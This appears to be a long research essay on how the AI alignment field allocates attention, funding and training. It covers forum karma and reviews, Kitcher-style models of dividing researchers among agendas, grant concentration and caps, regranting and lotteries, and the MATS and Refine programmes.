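Each December, LessWrong asks its users which posts from the previous year still seem valuable. *Are we full of bullshit?* sets out the rules for the review that began in December 2025. Each voter gets 500 points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them: 1 point for strength 1, 10 for strength 4 and 45 for strength 9. Posts with at least two positive votes go on to a month of discussion, and those that receive at least one review go on to a final vote.

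LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that users nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts written in 2024. Of the nominated posts, 196 received a review and a positive vote total, and the site chose 50 for its list of the year's best. The waiting period removes much of the advantage of a fast start, because a follower's vote in the first hour no longer affects the ranking. But people nominate what they remember, and 86% of posts were never nominated. Votes also counted in proportion to the voter's strong-vote weight. Joe Carlsmith took six of the 50 places, including first. His posts may have deserved them, but the results alone cannot show whether equally good posts went unread.

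### Two experiments on visible popularity

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested whether early popularity leads to more popularity. They invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers assigned everyone else at random to one of eight separate "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero.

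Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts, and the inequality grew when the researchers listed songs in order of popularity. Luck also mattered more. One song that ranked 26th in the group without counts came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song in the top five without counts had only about a 50% chance of reaching the top five in a given world.

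In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) followed 101,281 new comments on a news-sharing site over five months, after giving about 4,000 of them an upvote at random and about 2,000 a downvote. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote a comment that had received an added upvote, and its final score was 25% higher on average. An added downvote attracted further downvotes, but other readers cancelled them out, and the final score hardly changed. This herding was clear for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those on economics or information technology.

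Expert readers might follow the crowd less. A researcher who knows a subject can check an argument, has a professional reason to find mistakes and may enjoy disagreeing. The weak results for economics and information technology fit this, although most people voting on those comments were presumably not experts. But much alignment work is hard to judge even for specialists, and the earlier evidence from biomedicine suggests that readers rely on reputation most when work is hard to judge. Forum readers also see the author's name, whereas people choosing between unknown bands had no reputations to go by.

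A forum post that starts slowly soon leaves the front page, an effect that neither experiment tested. In the song experiment, all 48 songs stayed on the page, so a good one that started slowly could recover. The experiment could therefore understate the effect of an early lead on a forum, even if expert readers are harder to sway. Nobody seems to have run either experiment on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.

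### What karma does and doesn't measure

Karma totals show how much attention a few people have accumulated. In May 2026, LessWrong's leaderboard listed 183,988 accounts. The top 50 had about 1.68 million points between them. The top ten held 41% of those points, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the site, held almost a tenth.

But the leaderboard is a poor guide to who is influential now. Points never expire, so an author who stopped posting years ago keeps a high rank. A commenter on LessWrong's *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018) suggested letting karma decay because totals reward time spent on the site. The totals also count comments as well as posts, on every subject, and the leaderboard includes several of the site's staff. Two accounts in the top 50, Viliam and Viliam_Bur, probably belong to one person, who would rank eighth if they were combined.

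Scores have also inflated, because users' votes carry more weight as they gain karma, so the same number of voters now produces a higher score. *Revisiting the karma system* raised this problem about the EA Forum. When that forum introduced heavier votes in 2018, it apparently left earlier votes unchanged, according to a comment on *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy*.

Alignment researchers' places on the list illustrate the problem. Stuart Armstrong, the most prolific author in the 2022 map of the field, is 42nd. Vanessa Kosoy is not in the top 50, although she leads one of the small theory agendas and LessWrong singled out her reviews for praise in the 2024 results. A better measure would count how many different people read and voted on each author's alignment posts in the past year.

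Karma is also biased towards posts that many people feel able to judge. Suppose that 40 people can follow a proof about self-modifying agents, and 36 of them upvote it. An essay on how the community should behave interests 400 people, of whom 120 upvote it and 40 downvote it. At one point per vote, the essay scores 80 and the proof 36, although nine in ten of the proof's readers liked it. Its higher score then keeps the essay on the front page for longer, where it gets more votes.

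The EA Forum's own figures fit this pattern. All ten of its highest-scoring posts from 2022 were about the community, although such posts received less than a third of all karma that year. Karma also only partly reflects lasting value. When users later rated posts from the forum's whole history, more than half of their top 150 were outside the top 371 by karma, even after adjusting for inflation in karma.

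The EA Forum has tried two remedies. It gave community posts their own section of the front page, and in March 2023 it began collapsing that section by default (EA Forum, *Design changes and the Community section*). In July 2026, *The Featured Page* (Tremlett, 2026) introduced a homepage of posts that moderators choose for their potential to change how people use their money or careers. Nearly any post outside the excluded categories also qualifies automatically once it passes 100 karma. Tremlett expected moderators to add about six posts a week and the karma rule to add about two. The rule can bring in good posts that moderators miss, but not those that voters miss too. One commenter objected that the page would send still more readers to posts that were already popular.

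### Why weight votes at all

Equal votes would be simpler, but they would let anyone who can bring a crowd sway a forum's scores. If a hundred new accounts arrive to support a bad post, they add 100 points. Ten users with 25,000 karma each can cancel that with strong downvotes. With equal votes, they would lose by ten to one. According to a comment on LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, the site originally weighted votes partly to keep its culture through periods of rapid growth. The case for weighting is stronger now that one person can use AI to fill a forum with plausible posts or run many accounts.

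Weighting votes by karma also reduces the moderators' work. In *Vote power should scale with karma*, a defender of the system writes that it helps make moderation sustainable, and says they usually agree when voters push a post below zero. High-karma users have usually read much of the forum and can recognise an old argument under a new name.

The same ten users can also bury a good post by a stranger, even without meaning to. Another participant in the discussion had seen reasonable comments sink after a couple of heavy downvotes, and suggested cutting the strongest vote on the EA Forum from about 8 points to 4 or 5. This seems a sensible compromise, because moderators and detection software now stop much of the flood before anyone votes, so vote weights are no longer the only defence against it.

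LessWrong could test whether weighting votes helps it identify good posts. It has a record of every vote, so it could calculate each post's first-week score with and without weights and see which better predicts the results of the annual review. It would have to count the review votes without weights, because otherwise the users whose votes count for more would have extra influence on both the first-week scores and the review.

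### Six remedies compared

| Remedy | How it would help | Main cost | Likely failure | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide scores or names for the first day | Readers judge the text before they know what others think | Readers lose a guide to what is worth opening | Rank or writing style gives the answer away | First-day votes agree better with later blind ratings |
| Reserve a place for random posts | Every post gets some readers | Readers see more weak posts | People learn to ignore the place | More new authors' posts do well than in a comparison group |
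| Review posts after a delay | Early luck fades | Volunteers' time | People nominate only what they remember | More winners that had little karma in their first month |
| Assign reviewers | An unknown author gets a careful reading | Perhaps an hour for each review | Reviewers favour their own approach | More first posts get a detailed reply within two weeks |
| Give prizes for criticism and replication | Money rewards work that votes undervalue | Prizes and judges | Entrants pick easy targets | More authors correct or withdraw claims |
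| Summarise little-read work | Readers can find an idea in a minute | Editing and checking | Summaries make a strange idea sound familiar | Later authors cite summarised posts more than similar ones left out |

A reserved place on the front page is the best option to try first, because it would take little work and would also show how many good posts the forum is missing. LessWrong users published about 13 posts a day in 2024, so a single place could show each new post for nearly two hours. A trial could give the place to a random half of the posts by authors with little karma and compare how many in each half reach 30 points within a month. With about 200 posts in each half, the site would probably detect a rise from 10% to 20% in the share reaching that score. If hardly any more posts did well with the place than without it, the present ranking would be hiding fewer good posts than its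 critics fear.

Hiding scores works only if the order of posts is also random, since readers can otherwise infer votes from a post's position. Hiding names is less promising in alignment, where a few hundred people know one another's subjects and style, and companies announce their papers elsewhere. Readers also have a good reason to want the name when a claim rests on experience they can't check. Forums could let authors hide their names for a day, which would most benefit newcomers with good posts.

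The annual review already exists, so fixing its main weakness would take little work. Organisers could add a random sample of a hundred posts that few people had opened and ask each voter to look at two or three. Most of these posts probably deserve little attention, but nobody can tell how many deserve more without such a sample.

The number of available reviewers limits how many posts a forum can assign for review. Ninety-four people wrote reviews of posts from 2024. If each reviewed one new post a month, and every post had two reviewers, they would cover 47 of roughly 400 posts. The forum should reserve these reviews for alignment posts by new authors that have passed moderation, and at least one of the two reviewers should work on a different agenda from the author's. Otherwise the reviewers may apply the established authors' taste more thoroughly than voters do.

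Criticism needs some reward because the annual review can discourage it. A post needs one review to reach the final vote, so a critic who writes the first review helps the post advance. A commenter on *Are we full of bullshit?* proposed that critical reviews shouldn't count towards this requirement, a change that would cost nothing. The site also shows a critical review beside a winning post if the review has at least 10 karma, as it did with John Wentworth's objections to AI control. One strong vote from a user with 25,000 karma meets that threshold, while a newcomer supported only by other newcomers may need ten normal votes. Prizes would help most with replications, which take far longer than writing an objection and usually interest fewer people.

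Language models make summaries easy to produce, but the models make mistakes, such as the invented titles in the 2025 catalogue of agendas. Someone who knows the subject, preferably the original author, should check each summary. Editors should also draw part of the list at random, since they would otherwise summarise little-read work by people they already follow.

Spreading attention among more authors doesn't guarantee a wider range of ideas, so the forum should also label each post with its research agenda and track how readers divide their time among agendas.

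## How funding can support more lines of work

A researcher choosing what to work on usually asks which agenda is most likely to succeed, but a funder who supports a whole field has to decide how many people should work on each agenda. If everyone joins the most promising one, the last few dozen people add almost nothing to its chances of success, and nobody tries the alternatives.

### The best split for a field

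Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. Everyone agrees on which of two methods is more likely to work, so each chemist sensibly picks that one, and the community fails because only the other method could have found the answer. Kitcher also gave a real case, continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists kept developing the theory. Kitcher thought geology was better off for their persistence, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

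To find the best split, Kitcher gave each method a return function, which is its chance of success when n people work on it. In one version the chance is p(1 − e^(−kn)). It rises fastest with the first few people, at a rate set by k, and levels off at p.

Suppose 100 researchers can each work on agenda A or agenda B. Agenda A succeeds with probability P_A = 0.5(1 − e^(−n/20)) and agenda B with probability P_B = 0.2(1 − e^(−n/20)), where n is the number of researchers working on that agenda. If the two are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − P_A)(1 − P_B).

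| Researchers on A and B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 49.7% | 0% | 49.7% |
| 99 and 1 | 49.6% | 1.0% | 50.1% |
| 90 and 10 | 49.4% | 7.9% | 53.4% |
| 79 and 21 | 49.0% | 13.0% | 55.7% |
| 64 and 36 | 48.0% | 16.7% | 56.6% |
| 50 and 50 | 45.9% | 18.4% | 55.8% |

The best split is 64 to 36, although everyone agrees that A is two and a half times as promising. A loses less than two percentage points when 36 people move, because it was already crowded. More than half of the gain comes from the first ten people who move.

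A funder doesn't need to know the chances precisely, since an even split does almost as well as the best one. Overrating B also does little harm. If B's ceiling were really 2% instead of 20%, the 64 to 36 split would still give a 48.8% chance of success, less than a percentage point below the chance with everyone working on A.

The answer depends much more on how quickly an agenda becomes crowded. If both agendas needed ten times as many people to make the same progress, all 100 researchers should join A. Kitcher's own rule, which assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, is to divide the community when ln p_A − ln p_B is less than kN, where N is the number of researchers. Here the difference is 0.92 and kN is 5, so dividing is clearly better. If ten times as many people were needed, kN would be 0.5 and the rule would favour A alone.

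### When agendas fail together

It is doubtful that alignment research agendas succeed or fail independently. Two interpretability agendas may both require that a network's concepts can be read from its internal activity. If the concepts can't be read this way, both agendas will fail, however many people work on them.

Suppose agenda A has a 50% chance of being workable and agenda B has a 20% chance. If an agenda is workable, n researchers working on it have a 1 − e^(−n/20) chance of success. The best way to split researchers between the two agendas then depends on how likely it is that both are workable.

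| Chance that both are workable | Best split | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (they never both work) | 59 and 41 | 64.8% |
| 10% (independent) | 64 and 36 | 56.6% |
| 15% | 69 and 31 | 52.7% |
| 20% (B works only if A does) | 100 and 0 | 49.7% |

In the last row, B never succeeds when A fails, so a 64 to 36 split would lower the chance of success to 48.6%. Real agendas probably fall between the extremes. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin call the assumption that research strategies are perfectly correlated "equally unsatisfactory" to the opposite assumption.

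An agenda with new methods and vocabulary may look very different from the main ones in a map of the literature and still depend on the same assumption. Before backing a new agenda for the sake of variety, a funder should therefore ask in what circumstances it would succeed while the main ones failed.

### Letting researchers sort themselves

Kitcher also asked whether ambition could lead researchers to spread across methods without a planner. Suppose that whoever finds the answer wins a prize, and that everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of being that person. A crowded method then becomes less attractive. In the example above, if researchers ignore the chance that both agendas succeed, they stop switching agendas when 79 are on A and 21 are on B. This split gives the field a 55.7% chance of success and achieves most of the possible gain.

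In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) used similar reasoning to explain why scientists give all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. The rule allocates effort well when a second success adds little, as when two teams find the same structure. It suits alignment less well, because a second method that works could catch the failures of the first.

The argument also assumes that researchers know roughly how many people work on each agenda and how promising it is. Kitcher admitted that this was an idealisation, but thought that scientists often have a rough sense that a method is overcrowded. Small changes to two assumptions undo the conclusions that Kitcher and Strevens reached, according to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a project summary that names Ryan Muldoon as one of the critics. The assumption about knowledge is especially weak for alignment, where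 the first shallow review found almost no shared knowledge of who was doing what. Publishing a yearly count of people per agenda would be a cheap way to improve that knowledge.

Even well-informed researchers can all stay on one agenda when another needs a minimum number of people. Kitcher's other return function rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. Suppose that A and B follow it, with the same ceilings as before, and that each needs 25 people to reach its ceiling. With all 100 researchers on A, each has a 0.5% chance of the prize. Someone who moved to B alone would have only a 0.09% chance, so nobody moves. If a laboratory of ten moved together, each member would have a 0.7% chance, and others would follow until about 28 people were on B.

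Kitcher concluded that some local autocracy can help a field, because a laboratory director can move a whole group to a new subject. This supports the view that leading researchers can widen a field. A funder can do the same by paying several people to start on a new subject together, instead of waiting for one person to start alone.

### Whether less communication helps

Communication among researchers affects how long a field keeps pursuing alternative approaches. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated small groups of researchers choosing between an old method that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. The researchers don't know whether the new method is slightly better or worse. In each round, they use whichever method they prefer, then revise their beliefs based on their own results and those of the people they talk to.

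When everyone shared results, a run of unlucky ones could persuade the whole group to abandon the new method, and nobody then collected the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. When each researcher heard from only two others, misleading results spread more slowly, and the group took longer but was more likely to settle on the better method.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports results from the simulation with many other values. The new method's success rate ranged from 50.1% to 70%, the group from 4 to 100 people, and trials per round from 1 to 6,000. Sparse communication helped only when there were few researchers, each round produced little evidence, and the two methods were almost equally good. In easier conditions, it slowed the group down without any benefit.

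With Zollman's original numbers, the problem is extremely hard. It takes about a million trials for a gap of 0.1 percentage points to reach twice the standard error, the usual margin for ruling out chance, but only about 400 for a gap of five points.

The alignment field is small and its evidence is often weak, so it may fall within the narrow range of conditions where the effect appears. But the model assumes that researchers can try a method repeatedly and count its successes, which they can't do for most theoretical work. Rosenstock and colleagues regard such models as a reason to investigate real communities, not as a guide to running them. Asking alignment researchers to share less would also make it harder for them to find one another's errors.

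Zollman found that starting some researchers with beliefs too strong for a few bad results to change also preserved variety. A funder can imitate this by offering multi-year grants. The researchers can read everything others publish, but an early disappointment or a rival's early success doesn't end their funding.

### A few large grants or many small ones

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviews 92 papers on how funders should divide money among individuals and groups. Nineteen tested whether larger grants were associated with better performance. Seventeen of those found no gain, a loss, or gains that shrank above a certain grant size. The other two found gains but did not check whether they tapered off.

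The amount of funding at which returns start to shrink varies greatly. In a study of American grants for general medical sciences, laboratories with more than about $250,000 to $300,000 in funding produced only modestly more, and average output fell above about $750,000. In a study of mental health grants, returns diminished only above about $4.5 million per grant.

Most of these studies measured papers or citations. They can suggest that a funder loses little output by spreading money among more recipients, but they don't show whether the extra ones pursue different ideas. Almost half of the 92 papers cover medical research, and more than half concern the United States or Canada.

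Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, examined 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology. They assumed that impact follows

I = aFᵇ

where F is the researcher's funding. If b is below 1, doubling a grant less than doubles the impact. For papers by animal biologists, b was 0.40, so someone with twice as much money published about 32% more. Two people with half as much each would publish about 50% more between them than one person with the whole sum. Most of the other estimates of b were also below 1. The two exceptions were both in chemistry: 1.14 for citations, and 1.12 for papers when the analysis left out the researchers with the smallest grants. Both were too uncertain to distinguish from 1.

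Small grants also did better at producing highly cited work. Fortin and Currie compared one researcher who had twice the average funding with two who had the average. The pair's best paper received more citations on average, and they wrote 20% more high-impact papers. Funding explained at most 28% of the differences between researchers, so a funder who can't predict who will do the best work gains more from funding another person than from giving the same person more money.

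The comparison shows only a correlation, and some projects receive larger grants because they cost more. But researchers whose grants grew over the following years did not, on average, publish more, which also suggests the extra money had little effect.

The Canadian result may not carry over to alignment. Universities usually pay their professors' salaries, and the Canadian grants covered supplies, students and fieldwork, so a professor with a small grant could still do research. An independent alignment researcher may need a grant to cover living expenses. Splitting a $120,000 grant between two such researchers could leave neither able to work full time.

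Having many funders doesn't guarantee variety. Madsen and Aagaard (2020), in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, found that much of the money in Denmark went to a small elite of researchers and a very select group of topics. They suggest that this happens partly because funders have overlapping priorities and don't coordinate enough. Foundations may all fund the same people even if each one's choice is reasonable.

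### Limits on how much one person can hold

In 2017, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed to limit how much support one scientist could have. It would have scored every grant on a Grant Support Index. Anyone with more than 21 points would have had to reduce their load, according to ATS's *NIH Scraps Controversial Grant Cap*. Research Professional News' *NIH scraps plans for a cap on grant numbers* (2017) reports that scientists and the agency's advisers feared the limit would discourage collaboration, complex trials and training.

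NIH dropped its proposed grant cap in June, about a month after announcing it. Kwon's *Proposed NIH Grant Cap Criticized* reports that the agency instead planned to set aside $1.1 billion over five years, enough for about 2,400 grants, for early- and mid-career researchers whose proposals had scored well but narrowly missed funding. This plan was probably easier to introduce because it gave money to less established researchers without taking existing grants from anyone.

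The agency tried again in June 2026, when NIH's *Request for Information* (2026) proposed a cap of two, three or four research project grants per principal investigator, the scientist formally in charge. A cap of four would free $1.28 billion, enough for 1,900 more grants, while a cap of two would free $3.53 billion, enough for 5,230. A cap of three or four would affect few investigators, since only 3.6% had four or more grants in 2025. NIH's reasons included evidence that large teams are less innovative, which is still disputed.

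Nearly 3,300 people and organisations responded. About 40% opposed the cap, 27% supported it and 32% had mixed views, according to NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026). The agency had not yet decided when it published these figures in August. A federation of American biology societies supported the cap and recommended setting it at three, Cobb (2026) reports in *Washington Update*.

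Both sides feared that scientists would hand the formal title to a colleague while keeping control of the work. They also expected people to apply for fewer, larger grants. In about 750 responses, people suggested limiting dollars instead of the number of grants, which would solve the problem of larger grants but would not stop scientists from handing off the title.

A cap also doesn't support new ideas by itself. In one of NIH's examples, a scientist over the limit passes a grant to an assistant professor "who conducts similar research", which changes who runs the work but not the number of research lines. If the freed money goes to new applicants, the same review panels will choose them, with the same preferences as before.

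A cap would be even less useful in alignment. Many of the largest teams work for companies, which don't depend on grants. Some small agendas have only one organisation able to pursue them, and capping that organisation's funding would reduce the variety the cap was meant to protect. A funder worried about dependence on one group could instead limit that group's share of the money for a single crowded agenda.

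### Who decides in alignment

The variety of research that gets funded depends on how many people can independently approve a project. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, relies on its own staff to choose grants. A single organisation can still deliberately fund a range of work. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. But its staff also chose those areas, and applicants with ideas outside them had to justify their proposals more fully.

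The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, asks several recommenders to assess the same applicants. Each recommender estimates how valuable successive amounts of money would be to each applicant. A program then simulates the recommenders taking turns to give small sums to whichever applicant they currently rate highest. The donors decide how much influence each recommender has. One enthusiastic recommender can get a project funded even if the others see little value in it.

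A small committee at the Long-Term Future Fund assesses applications, many of them from individuals. Because the members combine their ratings, an unusual project usually needs more than one supporter. Manifund gives budgets to individual regrantors, who choose projects on their own. In 2023, several of them backed the early work of Timaeus, a group that studies how structures form inside a neural network during training. This is one of the clearer cases of independent judges helping a new research agenda start.

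Two British public bodies choose what to fund in opposite ways. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with partners from government, industry and philanthropy, uses an open competition with expert review. It set out to attract people from other subjects, such as complexity theory and economics. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives programme directors wide freedom to build programmes around their own ideas. Its Safeguarded AI programme grew out of David Dalrymple's plan to use mathematical models and proofs to guarantee that AI systems behave safely. Because one person could back that approach, it probably received far more money than a committee would have risked on it.

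In companies, managers decide which research to fund, usually without outside review. A company can start an agenda quickly and give its researchers access to the newest models, but it can also end the agenda just as quickly when its priorities change.

The effective number used earlier for agendas can also measure how concentrated these decisions are. Suppose one funder supplies 60% of the money and four others supply 10% each. The effective number of funders is 1/(0.6² + 4 × 0.1²), or 2.5. If the largest funder split half of its money equally among six independent regrantors, the effective number would rise to 6.9 without anyone donating more. The true gain would be smaller if the funder chose regrantors who shared its staff's opinions.

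### Ways to back more agendas

Regrantors help most when they disagree. Suppose each of five judges has a 20% chance of liking an unusual proposal, independently of the others. If funding requires three votes, the proposal has a 5.8% chance of approval. If any one judge can fund it alone, the chance is 67%. If all five always agree, the chance is 20% under either rule, the same as with a single judge.

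The drawback is that weak proposals also need only one supporter. A proposal that each of five judges has a 5% chance of liking would almost never get three votes, but at least one judge would fund it 23% of the time. Regrantors should make small first grants and publish their reasons, so that later funders can decide which projects to continue. A funder should choose regrantors from different research agendas, including some who think its own priorities are mistaken.

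In a partial lottery, reviewers reject proposals below a quality bar and draw lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used lots for its Explorer grants since 2013. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when proposals near the funding line are too close to rank, and the British Academy began using lots for small grants in 2022. These funders have shown that a lottery is practical, but that isn't evidence that it widens the range of ideas.

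A lottery can only reproduce the mix of proposals that pass the bar. Suppose 60 proposals pass, 45 of them on a popular agenda, and the funder can afford 20. A panel that prefers familiar work might choose all 20 from the popular agenda, while a lottery would on average choose 15 from it and five others. But a lottery will not help researchers with unusual ideas if they never apply, or if the reviewers who set the bar reject their work as unclear.

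Drawing lots also creates a fair experiment. Winners and losers differ only by luck, so a funder could follow both groups and learn how a grant affects what people study later. The comparison would be cleaner than one between applicants who narrowly won and those who narrowly lost, as in Bol and colleagues' study of Dutch grants.

The most direct remedy is to reserve part of the budget for agendas that have no other funder. In the worked example, moving ten out of 100 researchers achieved more than half of the possible gain, so a reserve of about 10% is a reasonable starting point. The most likely problem is that applicants will relabel familiar work as a new agenda to get funding. Outside reviewers could check each proposal against a fixed list of agendas and assess whether the proposed work could succeed if the popular agendas failed.

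These remedies work better together. A large funder could reserve a tenth of its alignment budget, divide it among several regrantors who don't confer, and let them draw lots when they can't rank good proposals. Each grant should last at least two years, because a new agenda will rarely produce results sooner. To check whether the reserve worked, the funder could count how many of the agendas it funded still had paid researchers after three years, and how many had attracted people with no tie to the first recipient. It should compare these counts with those for eligible agendas that lost the draw, since some of the funded agendas would have found money anyway.

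### Work that needs large sums

The main objection to spreading money is that some research is impossible on a small budget. If an experiment needs $1 million of computing power, ten groups with separate grants of $100,000 can't each run it. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, an article from 2025, notes that science often advances by building expensive shared facilities such as telescopes and supercomputers. It adds that small groups often have too few members for their interactions to transform the work.

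Kitcher's two return functions show when the objection holds. Suppose a funder can pay 25 researchers and choose among five independent agendas, each with a ceiling of 20%.

| How progress depends on people | All 25 on one agenda | Five on each agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Fast at first, then slower | 14% | 20% |
| Slow until a group is large enough | 20% | 10% |

The figures are the chance that at least one agenda succeeds. The first row uses the same curve as the worked example, and the second assumes that an agenda needs 25 people to reach its ceiling. Spreading people across more agendas raises the chance by almost half in one row and halves it in the other.

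Agent foundations probably fits the first row, because one person can make progress without a trained model. Work that involves training large models, or testing safeguards on the newest ones, is closer to the second row. For research in general, *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* puts the critical mass at about five to eight people per group and finds no conclusive evidence that larger groups are more efficient. Many alignment organisations have about five people or fewer, so they may gain more from a few extra colleagues than from competition with a new group.

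AI agents may be lowering the minimum funding needed to try some ideas on small models. Wen and colleagues, for example, ran their nine Claude agents for about $18,000. But agents don't give researchers access to a company's unreleased systems, and they may suggest the same few ideas to every group that uses them.

A funder can also provide expensive shared resources while letting each team choose its own research question. It could buy computing power in bulk, negotiate access to models and employ engineers, then let independent judges decide which groups use these resources. Small teams would then share costs that none could meet alone. The Alignment Project already combines grants with access to computing power.

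Grants can grow in stages for agendas that will eventually need a large team. A regrantor might pay two people for a year to find out whether an idea deserves a proper test, and a larger funder might then pay for eight. The larger funder should set aside the money at the start. Otherwise, the field may end up with many promising pilot projects and no one able to continue them.

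## How training programmes shape new researchers' ideas

Funders can back a new line of work only if someone proposes it, and many newcomers to alignment learn what to propose on a training programme. Some programmes are apprenticeships, where a newcomer works on part of a senior researcher's agenda. Others are incubators, where newcomers have to come up with their own agenda and staff help them develop it. Apprentices get a workable problem and feedback from someone who knows it well, but they may also absorb the mentor's assumptions about which problems matter. Incubators give newcomers more freedom, though some may spend months on an idea that a specialist could have quickly ruled out.

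### Apprenticeship at MATS

MATS has run apprenticeships since late 2021. Its summer 2026 cohort was its largest up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. The 120 fellows equal about a fifth of the 604 technical researchers counted in the field in 2025, though some of the fellows worked on policy. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks with a mentor and can then apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months. About 80% of those who recently applied to extend were able to. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security.

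Fellows apply to streams, in which one or more mentors lead work on a shared agenda. Streams differ in how much choice fellows have over their projects. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the mentors of a cybersecurity stream say they will assign the project's direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. Anthropic's researchers propose projects but also let fellows propose their own, and one biosecurity mentor welcomes ideas they have never considered.

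A popular mentor can reach many newcomers. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, while only about 120 people worked in interpretability according to the 2025 count. His stream now covers reading a model's written reasoning as well as studying its internal activity, so the fellows may not all have learned the same method, but they all learned from him which problems are worth studying.

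MATS probably influences the range of ideas most when it chooses mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, and MATS expected to accept 80 fellows. It wanted experts with a range of perspectives to judge the mentors' research directions. After an earlier cohort, MATS had planned to reduce the large share of interpretability in its portfolio and set up an advisory board for choosing mentors. The choice matters more now because the share of prospective mentors MATS accepts fell from 100% in summer 2022 to 27% for winter 2026.

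The way a programme scores applicants can also favour familiar work. *Are the composite weights right?* (2026), an unsigned analysis of applications for summer 2026, describes how MATS scored people who wanted to do experimental research. Research skills made up half of the score. MATS multiplied this half by 1 if an applicant's experience closely matched their chosen streams, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. Someone with full marks on everything would score 10 out of 10 with a matching background and 8 with a distant one.

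The analysis found these multipliers close to optimal for predicting which applicants the mentors would rank. If mentors prefer people whose experience resembles their own work, a score that penalises everyone else will predict their choices well. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an overview of the same project, reports that application data explained only 8 to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. With predictions this weak, a programme would probably lose little by giving some places to unusual applicants who meet a minimum standard.

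People can still start something new after an apprenticeship. According to MATS, about 10% of alumni have co-founded AI safety organisations or research teams. One of these is Timaeus, whose early work several independent regrantors supported. However, a new organisation may pursue an old agenda, and some founders might have started theirs without MATS.

### Refine and its result

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, set up an incubator called Refine in 2022 to produce researchers with new agendas. Adam Shimi, who ran it, explained the reasoning in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). Shimi was concerned with conceptual research, which tries to work out what the alignment problem consists of and what a solution would look like. None of the existing approaches seemed to him likely to provide a full solution, and he saw three obstacles to finding others:

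- Almost all training relied on mentors from a few existing agendas, so newcomers learned to see the problem as their mentors did.
- Many people wrongly believed that they had to know all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning before they could start.
- Anyone who started alone had trouble getting feedback. The Alignment Forum provided little even for established researchers, and newcomers usually knew nobody they could ask.

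Refine therefore used a generalist mentor, Shimi, instead of specialists. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for five participants to attend from August to October 2022. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

Before starting, participants read posts by five researchers with different views of the problem. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment researchers can know anything about systems that don't exist yet. For the next ten weeks, each proposed an idea and discussed its assumptions, strengths and limits with Shimi. If the discussion suggested a way forward, the participant continued with the idea. Otherwise, they wrote it up and started another. Five established researchers, including Steven Byrnes and Vanessa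 Kosoy, agreed to judge at least some of the results.

Shimi reported the outcome that November in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. The programme aimed to create researchers with "their own radically different agendas", and he judged that none of the five participants had met that goal. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, another had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. Participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all five said Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

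Shimi gave three reasons for missing the target. Conjecture had advertised in effective altruism and rationalist communities, so it was never going to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. It had not selected strongly enough for the traits that independent research needs, and every participant was weak in at least one. The programme had also spent too much time on Shimi's own frameworks. He would have preferred to begin with explicit exercises, a quick tour of existing research and a determined search for flaws in current models of the problem.

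Shimi did not blame Refine's length. A commenter who later discussed the programme with him thought three months was clearly too short, but considered Refine more successful than Shimi did. The commenter argued that even a well-run incubator will rarely produce a new direction, and that the most common kind of success is a variation on an existing approach. Another participant in that discussion suggested judging whether people seemed well on the way to a promising direction.

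If each participant had a 10% chance of developing a radically different agenda, a cohort of five would produce none 59% of the time. Even with a 20% chance each, it would produce none about a third of the time. Refine's result is therefore weak evidence against incubators, although it does count against expecting most participants to succeed within three months.

Shimi also came to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions. He argued that it leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. He thought his team at Conjecture had a promising way to work on that question directly, so he planned no second cohort. His decision was partly about how to spend his own time, and he remained enthusiastic about programmes run by others, including MATS.

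### Bringing in people from other fields

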